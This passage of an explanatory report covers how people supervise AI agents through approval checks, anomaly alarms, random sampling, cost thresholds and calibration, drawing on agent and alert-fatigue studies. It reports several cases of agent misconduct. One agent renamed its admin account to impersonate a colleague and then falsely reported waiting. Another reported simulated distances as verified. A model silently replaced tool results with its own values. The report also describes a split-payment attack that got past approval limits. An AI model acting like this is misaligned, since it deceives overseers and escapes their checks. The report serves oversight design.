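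Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task was complete, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run. To measure how much an intervention helped, the researchers restored the simulation to that moment, let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own, and took the difference in success rates. They subtracted five percentage points for each intervention as a penalty for interrupting.

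All five supervisors did more good than harm, with net scores from +18.1 to +29.1 points. They intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and in one to eight of the 25 successful ones. But their interventions often didn't fix the run, and raised the success rate in failing runs by only 31 to 46 points. A person who stops at call 187 but can't tell what is wrong with it would have a similar problem.

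In a separate test, the researchers told the models that a run had failed and let them choose any step to correct. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, chose a step just before an irreversible action in 90% of its answers, although most steps in these runs were of other kinds. This supports checking just before irreversible actions. But its corrections raised the success rate by 45 points when it knew the run had failed, and by only 31 when it had to supervise live. None of the other three models that took both tests showed a statistically significant difference between the two.

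One possible reason is that GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early. In 81% of its live interventions in failing runs, it made the agent read a document or record instead of correcting the pending action. The agent still had to make the later decision by itself and could repeat its mistake.

These results come from one simulated business, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The researchers kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat, so the scores may not apply to occasional slips. An AI supervisor also reads every prompt in full, which a tired person may not do. The live supervisors could act only before irreversible actions, so the test does not show whether they would have done better with access to every step. Canale and Soulis point out that an agent might skip the refund policy at step 5 and not issue the wrong refund until step 40.

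## Anomalies, and why some routine actions should still be checked

If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, something may look odd in between, giving a person a chance to step in before the refund. The table lists four kinds of anomaly, with invented examples from the account-deletion job.

| Kind of anomaly | Example | What it has to be compared with | A possible innocent explanation |
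|---|---|---|---|
| Rare action | The agent changes a user's permissions, which it has never done in this job | Records of earlier runs | A database update made the change necessary |
| Departure from the plan | The agent emails customers before the deletion, but the plan put the emails last | The approved plan | Company policy requires notice first |
| Result that contradicts expectation | The search returns 9,400 accounts | An expected number, such as 3,100 | Nobody ran the job last year |
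| Sign of trouble | The same query fails 15 times, or a one-hour job is still running after four | Usual failure counts and running times | The database is down for maintenance |

Several kinds of anomaly can occur in one run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Renaming the account was outside the task, and the long wait was a sign of trouble. A rule that stopped the agent after ten idle turns would have ended the wait much sooner, but it would not have prevented the renaming.

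### Anomalies and errors

The wrong cutoff date in call 187 looks ordinary. Its effect, 9,400 deletions, is an anomaly only if someone expected about 3,100, based on the employee's memory or a log of earlier runs. If the job had never deleted more than 3,300 accounts, a program could use the log to flag 9,400 without relying on anyone's memory. On the first run, there would be no earlier log. And if the agent had made the same mistake in every earlier run, 9,400 would look normal and the program would flag the correct number.

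The number, like the preview in an approval prompt, should come from the database, not from the agent's report. Zhu and Cai argue that a check should compare the observed state of the environment with the goal instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded.

Anomalies can also occur in runs that produce the correct answer. In a pilot test for *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), researchers inserted faults into the results that tools returned to agents. Claude Sonnet 5 answered all 30 questions correctly, but in six of the runs it replaced a tool's result with its own value without saying so. An alarm for such replacements would have gone off in those six runs even though the answers were correct. A supervisor might still want to know about the replacements, because the agent could also replace a correct tool result in the same way.

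### Acting on an alarm and relaxing without one

An anomaly alarm saves attention only if the employee examines the calls it flags and stops worrying about the rest. Psychologists call the first behavior compliance and the second reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested how an alarm's mistakes affect each.

Their participants, 32 students, used a joystick to keep a moving target on course while also watching a gauge that was hard to read. Some had no help with the gauge, and others had an automated aid meant to give a spoken alert when the gauge left its safe range. This failure occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One version of the aid was always right. Two others were right in 60% of trials. One of these gave 32 false alarms and missed no failures, and the other missed 32 failures and gave no false alarms.

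False alarms reduced compliance. People took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm from the aid that often gave false ones, compared with 0.41 seconds for the perfect aid. False alarms also reduced reliance. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so people could safely have ignored the gauge when there was no alarm, but they kept checking it and steered worse. Their sensitivity to failures was 2.04, lower than the 3.03 of people with no aid.

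Misses affected only how much people relied on the aid's silence. People responded to the miss-prone aid's alarms as quickly as to the perfect aid's, but they watched the gauge more closely when the alarm was silent and caught 95% of the failures it missed. An employee supervising an agent probably wouldn't do as well. The researchers had told participants which kind of mistake to expect, and the screen showed after each trial whether they had been right. An employee who isn't told what the alarm misses will trust its silence too much.

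Such an aid has to be about 75% reliable to be worth using, according to Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review of earlier experiments, as cited in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. People may keep depending on a less reliable aid even though they would do better to ignore it.

That threshold is too low for an agent's tool calls, because wrong calls are much rarer than the failures in the gauge experiment. In the deletion job, an aid that correctly classified 75% of both right and wrong calls would raise about 60 false alarms per run.

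### Drug alerts that doctors override

Doctors have worked with this kind of alarm for years. When they prescribe two drugs that may interact badly, the hospital's software shows a warning, which they can usually override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), an unreviewed preprint covering 44 studies, estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the rate at 90%.

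Like a high approval rate for tool calls, a high override rate doesn't show how many decisions were wrong, because many of the alerts may not have warranted a change of prescription. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended something different in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of blood-thinning drugs accounted for almost half of the alerts, so a better rule for that combination alone might have spared doctors many interruptions.

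Even alerts that doctors usually override can do some good. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies of medication alerts, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Showing fewer alerts may help further. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* summarises a randomised trial in nine intensive care units. Staff gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when the software warned only about those combinations.

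But making an alert almost impossible to override is risky. In one study in the review, such an alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. A company that blocks every anomalous tool call could also stop an agent from doing something urgent and correct.

Doctors who override an alert chose the drugs themselves and often know why it doesn't apply. The employee supervising the agent in the deletion job did not choose the cutoff date, so an employee in that position may have less reason to override alerts as often as doctors do.

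### When faults enter a run

Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence in the run that could have exposed it, and how the agents responded.

The faults usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the larger of the study's two collections. In a run of 240 calls, that would be around call 43, long before the deletion at call 187. The comparison is loose because most runs in the study were much shorter.

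In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared before the final failure. The agents did nothing about it in 60 of those runs. In 41 of those 60, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify distances to gyms noted that they were "simulated", but still reported the gyms as verified.

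In 29 runs (31%), an agent or a checking tool flagged a problem. None of the agents' responses fully removed the fault. Typically, an agent noticed that it was stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the loop. It then got stuck again in a slightly different way.

The researchers studied only failed runs, which makes detection look less effective than it is. If an agent had spotted a fault and fully repaired it, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The study therefore can't show how often detection works in general, but it does show that noticing a problem isn't enough if the agent keeps the belief that caused it.

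The annotations also need checking. An AI model, Claude, read each run and recorded the faults, and the researchers have not yet measured how well its judgments agree with those of human annotators. They did compare 88 runs with existing human labels of the decisive mistake, and in 59% of them Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of the human label. The two steps need not match, because a fault can begin before the step that makes failure certain.

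### Checking only the last consequential step

Suppose that at call 43, the agent in the deletion job saves a note defining an inactive customer as one who has bought nothing for two years. Saving a note is a routine action. The agent then uses the definition to select accounts, draft emails and write a report for the sales team. At call 187, the employee sees that some accounts belong to people who logged in that morning and refuses the deletion.

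The refusal prevents the most serious damage, so a check at that point is still valuable. But the wrong definition remains in the agent's notes and has already affected the emails and the report. If the agent learns only that the employee refused the call, it may make another list from the same definition. The employee also needs to find out where the list came from, correct the note and have the agent redo the work that depended on it.

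Checking earlier would leave less to redo, but the person might have less evidence to judge by. In 32 of the study's 95 runs, evidence against the error was already present when the error entered, and in another 36 it appeared only later. A reviewer who looked at call 43 might see nothing wrong with the note until the agent retrieved the login dates.

Claude also judged that human review could have caught the fault in 33% of the runs, compared with 74% for an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored. These figures are informed guesses, because nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place. The systems in the study had no human supervisors, and almost none of the runs changed anything outside the agents' own workspace. The low figure for human review is therefore weak evidence against asking a person to approve a deletion.

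### Boundaries, anomalies and routine actions compared

| Where the person checks | What it catches | What it misses | Demand on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision boundaries | Calls that are irreversible, exceed the agent's authority or need the person's preference, even if they look ordinary | Earlier faults in reversible steps, and wrong values that the prompt doesn't make clear | A few calls per run, each needing careful reading |
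| Anomalies | Unusual actions and results, including early ones, and runs that have stalled | Errors that look normal, especially when nobody knows what to expect | Low if false alarms are rare, high if they are common |
| Every routine action | In principle, any error that is visible in a call, including early ones | In practice, many visible errors, because people stop reading carefully | Hundreds of calls per run, nearly all of them correct |

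Boundary checks and anomaly alarms work well together because a boundary check doesn't depend on the call looking odd, and an anomaly alarm can go off long before anything irreversible happens. Call 187 would trigger both if the company had a record of earlier deletions. The note at call 43 would trigger neither, because it is easy to undo and looks like any other note.

Sending every routine action to a person might catch the note, but it could also make the person miss something worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. The simulated reviewer was perfect for the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest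 64% of actions.

The simulation involved no people, and its result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. It shows that extra checks can do harm if people tire that quickly, but not how many calls a real person can review before that happens.

### Sampling routine actions at random

A company can instead check a small random sample of the calls that its other triggers let through, mainly to estimate how many errors those triggers miss.

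Suppose the company runs 100 jobs like the account deletion. In each one, the boundary and anomaly checks send 10 calls to the employee and let the other 230 through, so 23,000 calls run without the employee's review. A program randomly selects 1,150 of them (5%). A reviewer compares each one with the original request and the database, and finds that three are wrong.

Because the sample contains one call in 20, each error found represents about 20 errors. The company can estimate that 60 of the 23,000 calls were wrong. If the other checks caught 90 wrong calls in the same 100 jobs, they missed about 60 out of 150, or 40%.

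Three errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 175 wrong calls, so the checks could have missed from 12% to 66% of the errors. The estimate also assumes the reviewer recognised every wrong call in the sample. If the reviewer caught only 80% of them, the best estimate would rise from 60 to 75 wrong calls.

The sample caught only three of roughly 60 errors, so it would do little to protect any one customer. If a job has a single wrong routine call, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. But without the sample, the company might look at the 90 errors its checks had caught and conclude that the checks were working well.

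The program has to choose the calls at random. If reviewers picked calls that looked suspicious, they would be searching for anomalies again, and they couldn't multiply what they found by 20 to estimate the total. They can check the calls after they have run, because routine actions are easy to undo. At a minute per call, 1,150 calls would take about 19 hours, which the company could spread over several weeks.

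*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug alerts, used a similar method to look for bad decisions. Researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care providers who overrode alerts most often, and judged whether each override was appropriate. About 32% of the 496 overrides were inappropriate, which the override rate alone could not have shown. The figure applies only to those 62 providers.

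A small sample with no errors proves very little. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested how often agents cause damage and calculated that 16 runs without damage are compatible with a true damage rate of up to 20.6%. In the deletion job, a 5% sample from one run contains only 11 or 12 calls. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a percentage defines a review policy only if it comes with the number of cases people are expected to see.

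The number of random checks needed to find an error grows quickly as errors become rarer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates this number for audits of whether researchers understand the work they have done with AI. If 5% of projects would fail an audit, 14 random audits give a 50% chance of finding at least one failure, and 90 give a 99% chance. By the same formula, if one routine call in 240 is wrong, a reviewer would have to check about 170 calls for a 50% chance of finding an error and about 1,100 for a 99% chance. When failures are rare, the paper recommends choosing some audits by signs of risk and others at random.

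*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses random checks to adjust the threshold for asking a person. A program sends a human auditor every decision with a confidence score below the threshold, along with a small random share of the others. The threshold rises sharply when the auditor finds an error in one of the random checks, so the auditor sees more decisions. It falls slightly when the auditor finds an error in a decision that scored below the threshold. Without the random checks, the auditor would never see errors in decisions with high confidence scores.

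The method aims to keep the share of errors that nobody checks near a chosen target. Gibbs and colleagues prove that

|actual share − target share| ≤ (1/η + 1/γ) / n

where γ is the probability of a random check, η controls how far the threshold moves each time, and n is the expected number of errors. With a 5% random check, 1/γ is 20. Even ignoring the other term, it would take 400 errors to guarantee a result within five percentage points of the target. At one wrong call per deletion job, that means 400 jobs. With only ten errors, the formula guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that the auditor corrects every error they see, which people in the studies of agent supervision often failed to do.

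A company can get more from the same number of reviews by sampling some routine actions more heavily. Since faults often enter early, it could check 20% of the calls that save definitions, notes or lists for later use, and 2% of the rest. To estimate the total number of errors, it would count each one found as five in the first group and as 50 in the second. The wrong definition saved at call 43 would have a 20% chance of being checked, instead of 5%.

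## When interrupting a person is worth the cost

Boundary checks, anomaly alarms and random samples all take up someone's time, so a company still has to decide whether a particular request is worth making. For one agent and one call, the answer depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the call is wrong
- h, the chance that the person catches a wrong call (the hit rate)
- L, the loss avoided by stopping a wrong call
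- c, the cost of asking

If nobody checks the call, the expected loss is p × L. If someone does, the company pays c and still suffers the loss whenever the call is wrong and the person misses it, for a total of c + p × (1 − h) × L. Asking is cheaper when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

p × h × L > c

Suppose that one call in 500 is wrong, a wrong call costs $5,000, and asking takes $2 worth of an employee's time. The expected loss is then $10 per unchecked call. An employee who catches 60% of wrong calls saves an average of $6 per check, three times what the check costs. At a catch rate of 15%, the check saves only $1.50, which is less than the $2 it costs. The check breaks even at 20%, which is higher than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused.

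The cost of asking, c, should include needless stops. If the employee stops 5% of correct calls and each needless stop wastes $10, that adds about $0.50 to c.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) expresses the same comparison as a threshold on the agent's confidence. It assumes the person always gets the answer right, so the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 1 − c/L, or 99.96% in this example. If the person catches only a fraction h of errors, the threshold becomes 1 − c/(h × L), which is 99.93% for the employee who catches 60% of errors and 99.73% for the one who catches 15%. An agent that is right 499 times in 500 (99.8%) should therefore ask the first employee but not the second.

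The calculation changes if the person redoes the work instead of checking it, because they can also spoil a correct call. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) covers a similar case, where a junior agent can hand its task to a more reliable senior one. On its last step, the junior agent should hand over the task only if its confidence is below q − c/L, where q is the chance that the senior agent gets the task right. If q is 99%, a junior agent that is 99.8% sure should keep the task even if c is zero. The same would apply if the agent could hand the call to an employee who types in the arguments by hand and gets one call in a hundred wrong.

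Researchers were quantifying the burden of interruptions long before language models. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule appointments. LookOut estimated the chance that the user wanted an appointment and compared it with two thresholds. Below the lower one it did nothing, above the higher one it opened the calendar and filled in the details, and in between it prompted the user to say whether they wanted help. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the thresholds should change with the user's attention.

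An agent also has more choices than asking or going ahead. If it thinks there is an even chance that its cutoff date is wrong, it should recalculate the date before asking a person.

### How asking more can catch less

The rule treats h as a fixed number, but h may fall as requests become more frequent. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a run of 240 calls, in which a program ranks the calls by risk and sends the riskiest to the employee.

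| Requests per run | Wrong calls among those shown | Hit rate | Share of all wrong calls caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 20 | 85% | 75% | 64% |
| 100 | 97% | 40% | 39% |
| 240 | 100% | 25% | 25% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Going from 5 requests to 20 catches more errors, because the employee sees many more of the wrong calls and is only a little less attentive. Beyond 20, the loss of attention outweighs the extra coverage. An employee who sees every call catches fewer than half as many errors as one who sees 20.

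Testing each request separately would not prevent this. With one call in 500 wrong, a run contains 0.48 wrong calls on average, and each additional request between 20 and 100 covers another 0.15% of them. At $5,000 per error and a hit rate of 75%, the 21st request saves about $2.70, so it passes the test because it costs only $2. But each additional request also lowers the hit rate by about 0.44 percentage points, which makes the employee more likely to miss an error in the 20 riskier calls. That adds about $9, bringing the request's true cost to about $11, so the company should not make it.

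These figures depend entirely on how fast the hit rate falls. In Anthropic's test, the hit rate was lower late in a session, but Anthropic did not vary how often it asked. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) provides evidence on frequency from about 1.27 million software reminders, such as a prompt to offer a vaccine, shown to 112 primary care clinicians in community health centres. Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

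The number of patients a clinician saw had no detectable effect on acceptance, and acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that a company might gain more by removing repeated requests than by reducing the supervisor's total workload. However, an acceptance rate, like an approval rate, is not a hit rate, and clinicians who received more reminders may have received more useless ones.

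If people do tire within a session, a fixed threshold is a mistake. When the hit rate falls from 60% to 30%, the expected loss that justifies a $2 request doubles, from $3.33 to $6.67. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to make this kind of adjustment when deciding whether to classify an image itself or send it to an expert. The program counts the images the expert has already handled, so it may send a hard image to a fresh expert but classify an equally hard one itself later, when the expert is tired.

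Their experts also warm up before they tire. One starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% and then declines towards 50%. For the same amount of human work, the program was more accurate than methods that assume the expert never tires. But the experts were simulated, and the researchers chose how they tired.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates several policies for when to ask for approval, assuming that each prompt makes the person more likely to approve the next one. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of this fatigue. The paper concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

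People can also turn requests off when they are too frequent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports and finds that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some of these users had accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. An employee who turns requests off has a hit rate of zero, so the last row of the table may be too optimistic.

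### What a company would have to measure

| Quantity | How to measure it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a call is wrong | Review a random sample of each kind of call | Errors are rare, so the sample has to be large |
| Share of wrong calls that the requests cover | Compare errors in the calls shown with errors in a sample of the rest | Reviewers miss some errors in both groups |
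| Hit rate and false alarm rate | Plant errors among correct calls, and vary how many requests people receive | People may behave differently if they expect a test |
| Loss avoided | Add up the cost of past incidents and of restoring the data | Some harm, such as lost trust, has no obvious price |
| Cost of asking | Time the answer, the return to other work and any needless delay | The cost changes with what the person is doing |

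The calls that employees refuse understate an agent's error rate, because employees refuse only the errors they notice. If one call in 500 is wrong and employees catch 15% of the errors, they will refuse about one call in 3,300. A company that took this as the error rate would conclude that its agent is very reliable and that checking is a waste of money, when its employees are actually missing 85% of the errors. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated clicks on "allow" should not by themselves count as permission for the same action in future.

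Researchers have to show people good and bad requests to measure both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions, some unsafe and some legitimate, using one of four displays. Two of the displays contained the same facts, organised differently, so the researchers could separate the effect of organisation from that of extra information. Researchers would also have to vary the number of requests to find out how the hit rate depends on frequency, and 12 decisions may be too few for anyone to tire.

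The loss from a wrong call is usually harder to estimate than the other quantities, but a company may need only a rough figure. If reviewers catch 60% of wrong calls and one call in 500 is wrong, a $2 approval request is worth making when a wrong call would cost more than about $1,700. The loss is clearly above that for deleting 6,300 customers' accounts and below it for saving a temporary file in the wrong folder.

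### A model of when to check

A company also has to decide when in a run to ask. If the employee checks too rarely, an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows, but frequent checks waste time on correct work. Zhou and colleagues, whose study *When Should Users Check?* recorded the July 4th and July 9th mismatch, built a model of this trade-off. They based it on how their eight participants handled errors when they checked only at the end of a task:

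1. **Confirm.** The person looks at the current result and judges whether it is right.
2. **Diagnose.** If it is wrong, they go back and inspect the steps one at a time until they find the first error.
3. **Correct.** They tell the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

Participants confirmed the result in all 40 trials, went on to diagnosis in 35, and made a correction in 33. Seven of the eight participants disliked having to wait until the end to check.

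The model looks for the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time. Suppose that the person has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = confirmation + R × V(j) + Σ P(m) × [diagnosis + correction + redo + V(m − 1)]

R is the chance that all the steps since the last check are right. V(j) is the expected time from step j to the end under the best schedule, which is zero once the person has confirmed the final step. The sum covers every possible position of the first error, and P(m) is the chance that the first error is at step m. In that case, the person inspects each step from i + 1 to m, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The process then continues from step m − 1, the last step known to be right.

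A program solves the problem backwards from the end of the task because each value depends on later ones. In the paper's example, the agent's five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Correction time doesn't affect which schedule is best, because someone has to correct every error under any schedule.

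With only step 5 left, the person confirms the result, and there is a 15% chance that they have to inspect the step, have the agent redo it and check again. This gives V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), or about 1.5 units. With steps 4 and 5 left, checking after each one takes about 3.1 units, while a single check after step 5 takes about 2.4. The single check takes less because both steps are fairly reliable and there is little work to redo.

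According to the paper, a person who has confirmed step 1 should check after steps 2, 3 and 5. The formula as printed doesn't fully reproduce this schedule. From step 2, a single check at the end comes to 3.2 units, while checking after step 3 comes to 3.7 (lower is better), so the example is more useful for its method than for its exact answer.

A more reliable agent needs fewer checks. In a simulated image-editing task of 16 steps, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it had one check, at the end. When steps 6 to 9 were less reliable than the rest, the best schedule had more checks there. Checks were further apart when confirming took longer, or when inspecting or redoing a step was quicker.

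### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. They supervised each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, and the researchers chose in advance which step would go wrong.

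Intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for Overcooked and 7.5% for image editing. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred to check at the end, and two had no preference. Participants spent 38% less time on each confirmation because they had only the latest steps to consider.

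Intermediate checks helped mostly when the error came early. They cut task time by about 29% for errors near the start and about 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late errors. This fits the finding by Wang, Wen and colleagues that faults often arise early in a run, when there is still a lot of work to save.

The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers compared pairs of runs set up to have an error at the same place, but at the success rates they assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks could only add time to those. Newer agents may also be more reliable than the simulated one, which would reduce the number of checks worth making.

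The experiment's results also depend on how it counted time. On average, participants spent 78% of the completion time watching a loading screen while the agent worked. Someone who does other work during a run loses much less time when the agent has to repeat a step, but may lose more from each check because they have to stop what they are doing. The tradeoff also changes when several agents need the same person's attention.

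The experiment did not include a group that checked every step, so it shows only that the model's schedule was faster than a single check at the end. The researchers compared other frequencies in a simulation, running each schedule 5,000 times. Completion time was high with very few or very many checks, and lowest in between. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best schedule that placed checks at random, which suggests the number of checks mattered more than their exact positions. But the simulation relied on the same assumptions as the model.

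One of those assumptions is that a person who checks always recognises a wrong result. In the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an error in five of the 40 trials. A missed error would be especially harmful under the model, because once the person confirms a step, the program treats everything before it as correct.

The other important assumption is that the only harm from an error is the time spent redoing the work. For the account deletion, that would be the few seconds it takes to run the deletion again with the right date, and the formula would not count the harm to the 6,300 customers whose accounts were gone. The schedule for a very reliable agent could even have just one check, at the end, after the deletion. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest counting money and risk as well as time, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions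 however accurate the agent is.

### Simple rules for asking

Most companies don't have the figures these calculations need. Zhou and colleagues, in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, list common triggers for handing a decision to a person, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a similar rule, which is to escalate if any of these is true:

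- The agent's confidence is below a threshold.
- The action is irreversible.
- The cost is above the amount the agent may spend on its own.

In the calculation, confidence is a rough substitute for the chance of an error, and the other two conditions are rough substitutes for the size of the loss. The table gives invented examples of where each condition goes wrong.

| Condition | A request that isn't worth making | A wrong call that it lets through |
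|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The agent is unsure whether a draft should sound formal | A wrong cutoff date that the agent is sure about |
| Irreversible action | Permanently deleting an empty temporary file | Suspending 6,300 active accounts for a week |
| High spending | A large payment that the company makes every month | A mass deletion, which costs nothing to run |

Asking for approval when any of the three conditions is met covers more errors, since the wrong deletion that gets past the other two would still trigger the one on irreversible actions. It also produces more requests, and none of the conditions accounts for what share of errors the person catches or how much each request burdens them.

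Even so, as Horvitz pointed out, choosing a threshold by hand implies assumptions about those quantities. Suppose a company requires approval for every purchase of $100 or more, and a wrong purchase wastes the full price. If asking costs $2 and the employee catches 60% of errors, approval of a $100 purchase pays for itself only if at least 1 in 30 such purchases is wrong. A company that thinks its agent makes errors less often than that should raise the limit.

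Like the cap on deletions, a spending limit has to cover the whole run. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attack that split a payment into small pieces succeeded in every test without a limit on the total and in none with one.

Another approach is to decide first how many requests people can handle, then set the threshold for asking to match. *LEASH* (2026) takes this approach with a weaker agent that can hand a task to a stronger one. It measures the weaker agent's uncertainty on reference tasks and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of those tasks would exceed it. It uses the most uncertain step in each task, because one step is enough to trigger a handover. If a company instead set the threshold so that only 1% of individual calls exceeded it, about 91% of runs with 240 calls would contain at least one such call, assuming the calls are independent.

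With a fixed budget of human reviews, the agent's confidence scores only have to rank risky calls above safe ones, even if the scores themselves are inaccurate. But the budget may be wrong, and the program will send the most uncertain tasks to a person even in a week when all of them are fine.

### When the agent's confidence is wrong

A rule that compares an agent's confidence with a threshold works only if that confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the agent is right. About 998 in 1,000 calls made with 99.8% confidence should be correct.

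Suppose the agent is wrong once in 500 calls but estimates that it is wrong once in 5,000. With a loss of $5,000, a hit rate of 60% and a cost of $2 per check, it values a check at $0.60 and doesn't ask, although the check is worth $6. If the agent makes the opposite mistake, it spends $2 on checks that are worth $0.60. Each unnecessary check wastes $1.40, which is less than the $4 lost by skipping a worthwhile one, but the extra requests may also make the employee less attentive to the important ones.

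DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured calibration in eight language models. The models predicted decisions people had made, such as whether a guest canceled a hotel booking or a lender approved a loan. Each model then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass it to a person. The researchers first told the models how accurate their predictions were likely to be. They then removed that information and inferred how accurate each model believed it was from how often it passed predictions to a person.

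The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons (66%). Average accuracy was between 75% and 80% for every model, while their inferred beliefs about their accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini appeared well calibrated on average, with a belief of 80% and an accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some tasks and overestimated it by up to 27 on others.

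The models also differed in how uncertain they had to be before they asked a person. Some usually acted even when their chance of being right was only slightly above half, while others usually asked even when their accuracy was above 90%. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted how readily it asked. Replacing one model with another could therefore sharply change the number of requests, even if a company keeps its rules the same.

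Telling a model how bad an error would be helped in some cases. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, and let it reason for longer, it made the better choice 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to calculate the expected loss step by step. It then chose correctly in almost every test, including on a type of task it had not trained on. But this worked because the researchers supplied the likely accuracy. Without it, the model made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%.

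The arithmetic is therefore easy to teach, but it is hard to know how likely a particular call is to be wrong. These figures come from single predictions by fairly small models, so they may not apply to the strongest agents of late 2026. Calibration is also harder to check when errors are rare. Telling an error rate of one in 500 from one in 5,000 takes thousands of calls, and a company would need that many for each kind of call that matters.

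A company that has not measured its agent's calibration can still have the agent request approval when its confidence is low, but it shouldn't let the agent skip a required approval just because it is confident. Call 187 would go to the employee because the deletion is permanent, however sure the agent was about the date.

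## How many agents one person can supervise

The calculations so far were for an employee supervising one agent. Someone who supervises several has to divide their attention, so a request that is worth making for one agent may delay another. Robotics researchers studied the same problem long before language models could use tools. They use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can supervise effectively.

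### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with a simple robot that drives in a chosen direction until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. While it drives, the person can ignore it. The neglect time is how long the robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and the interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working well again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, write the fan-out as

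fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, its fan-out is 12/3 + 1, or 5. While the first agent works, the person has time to help four others before returning to it.

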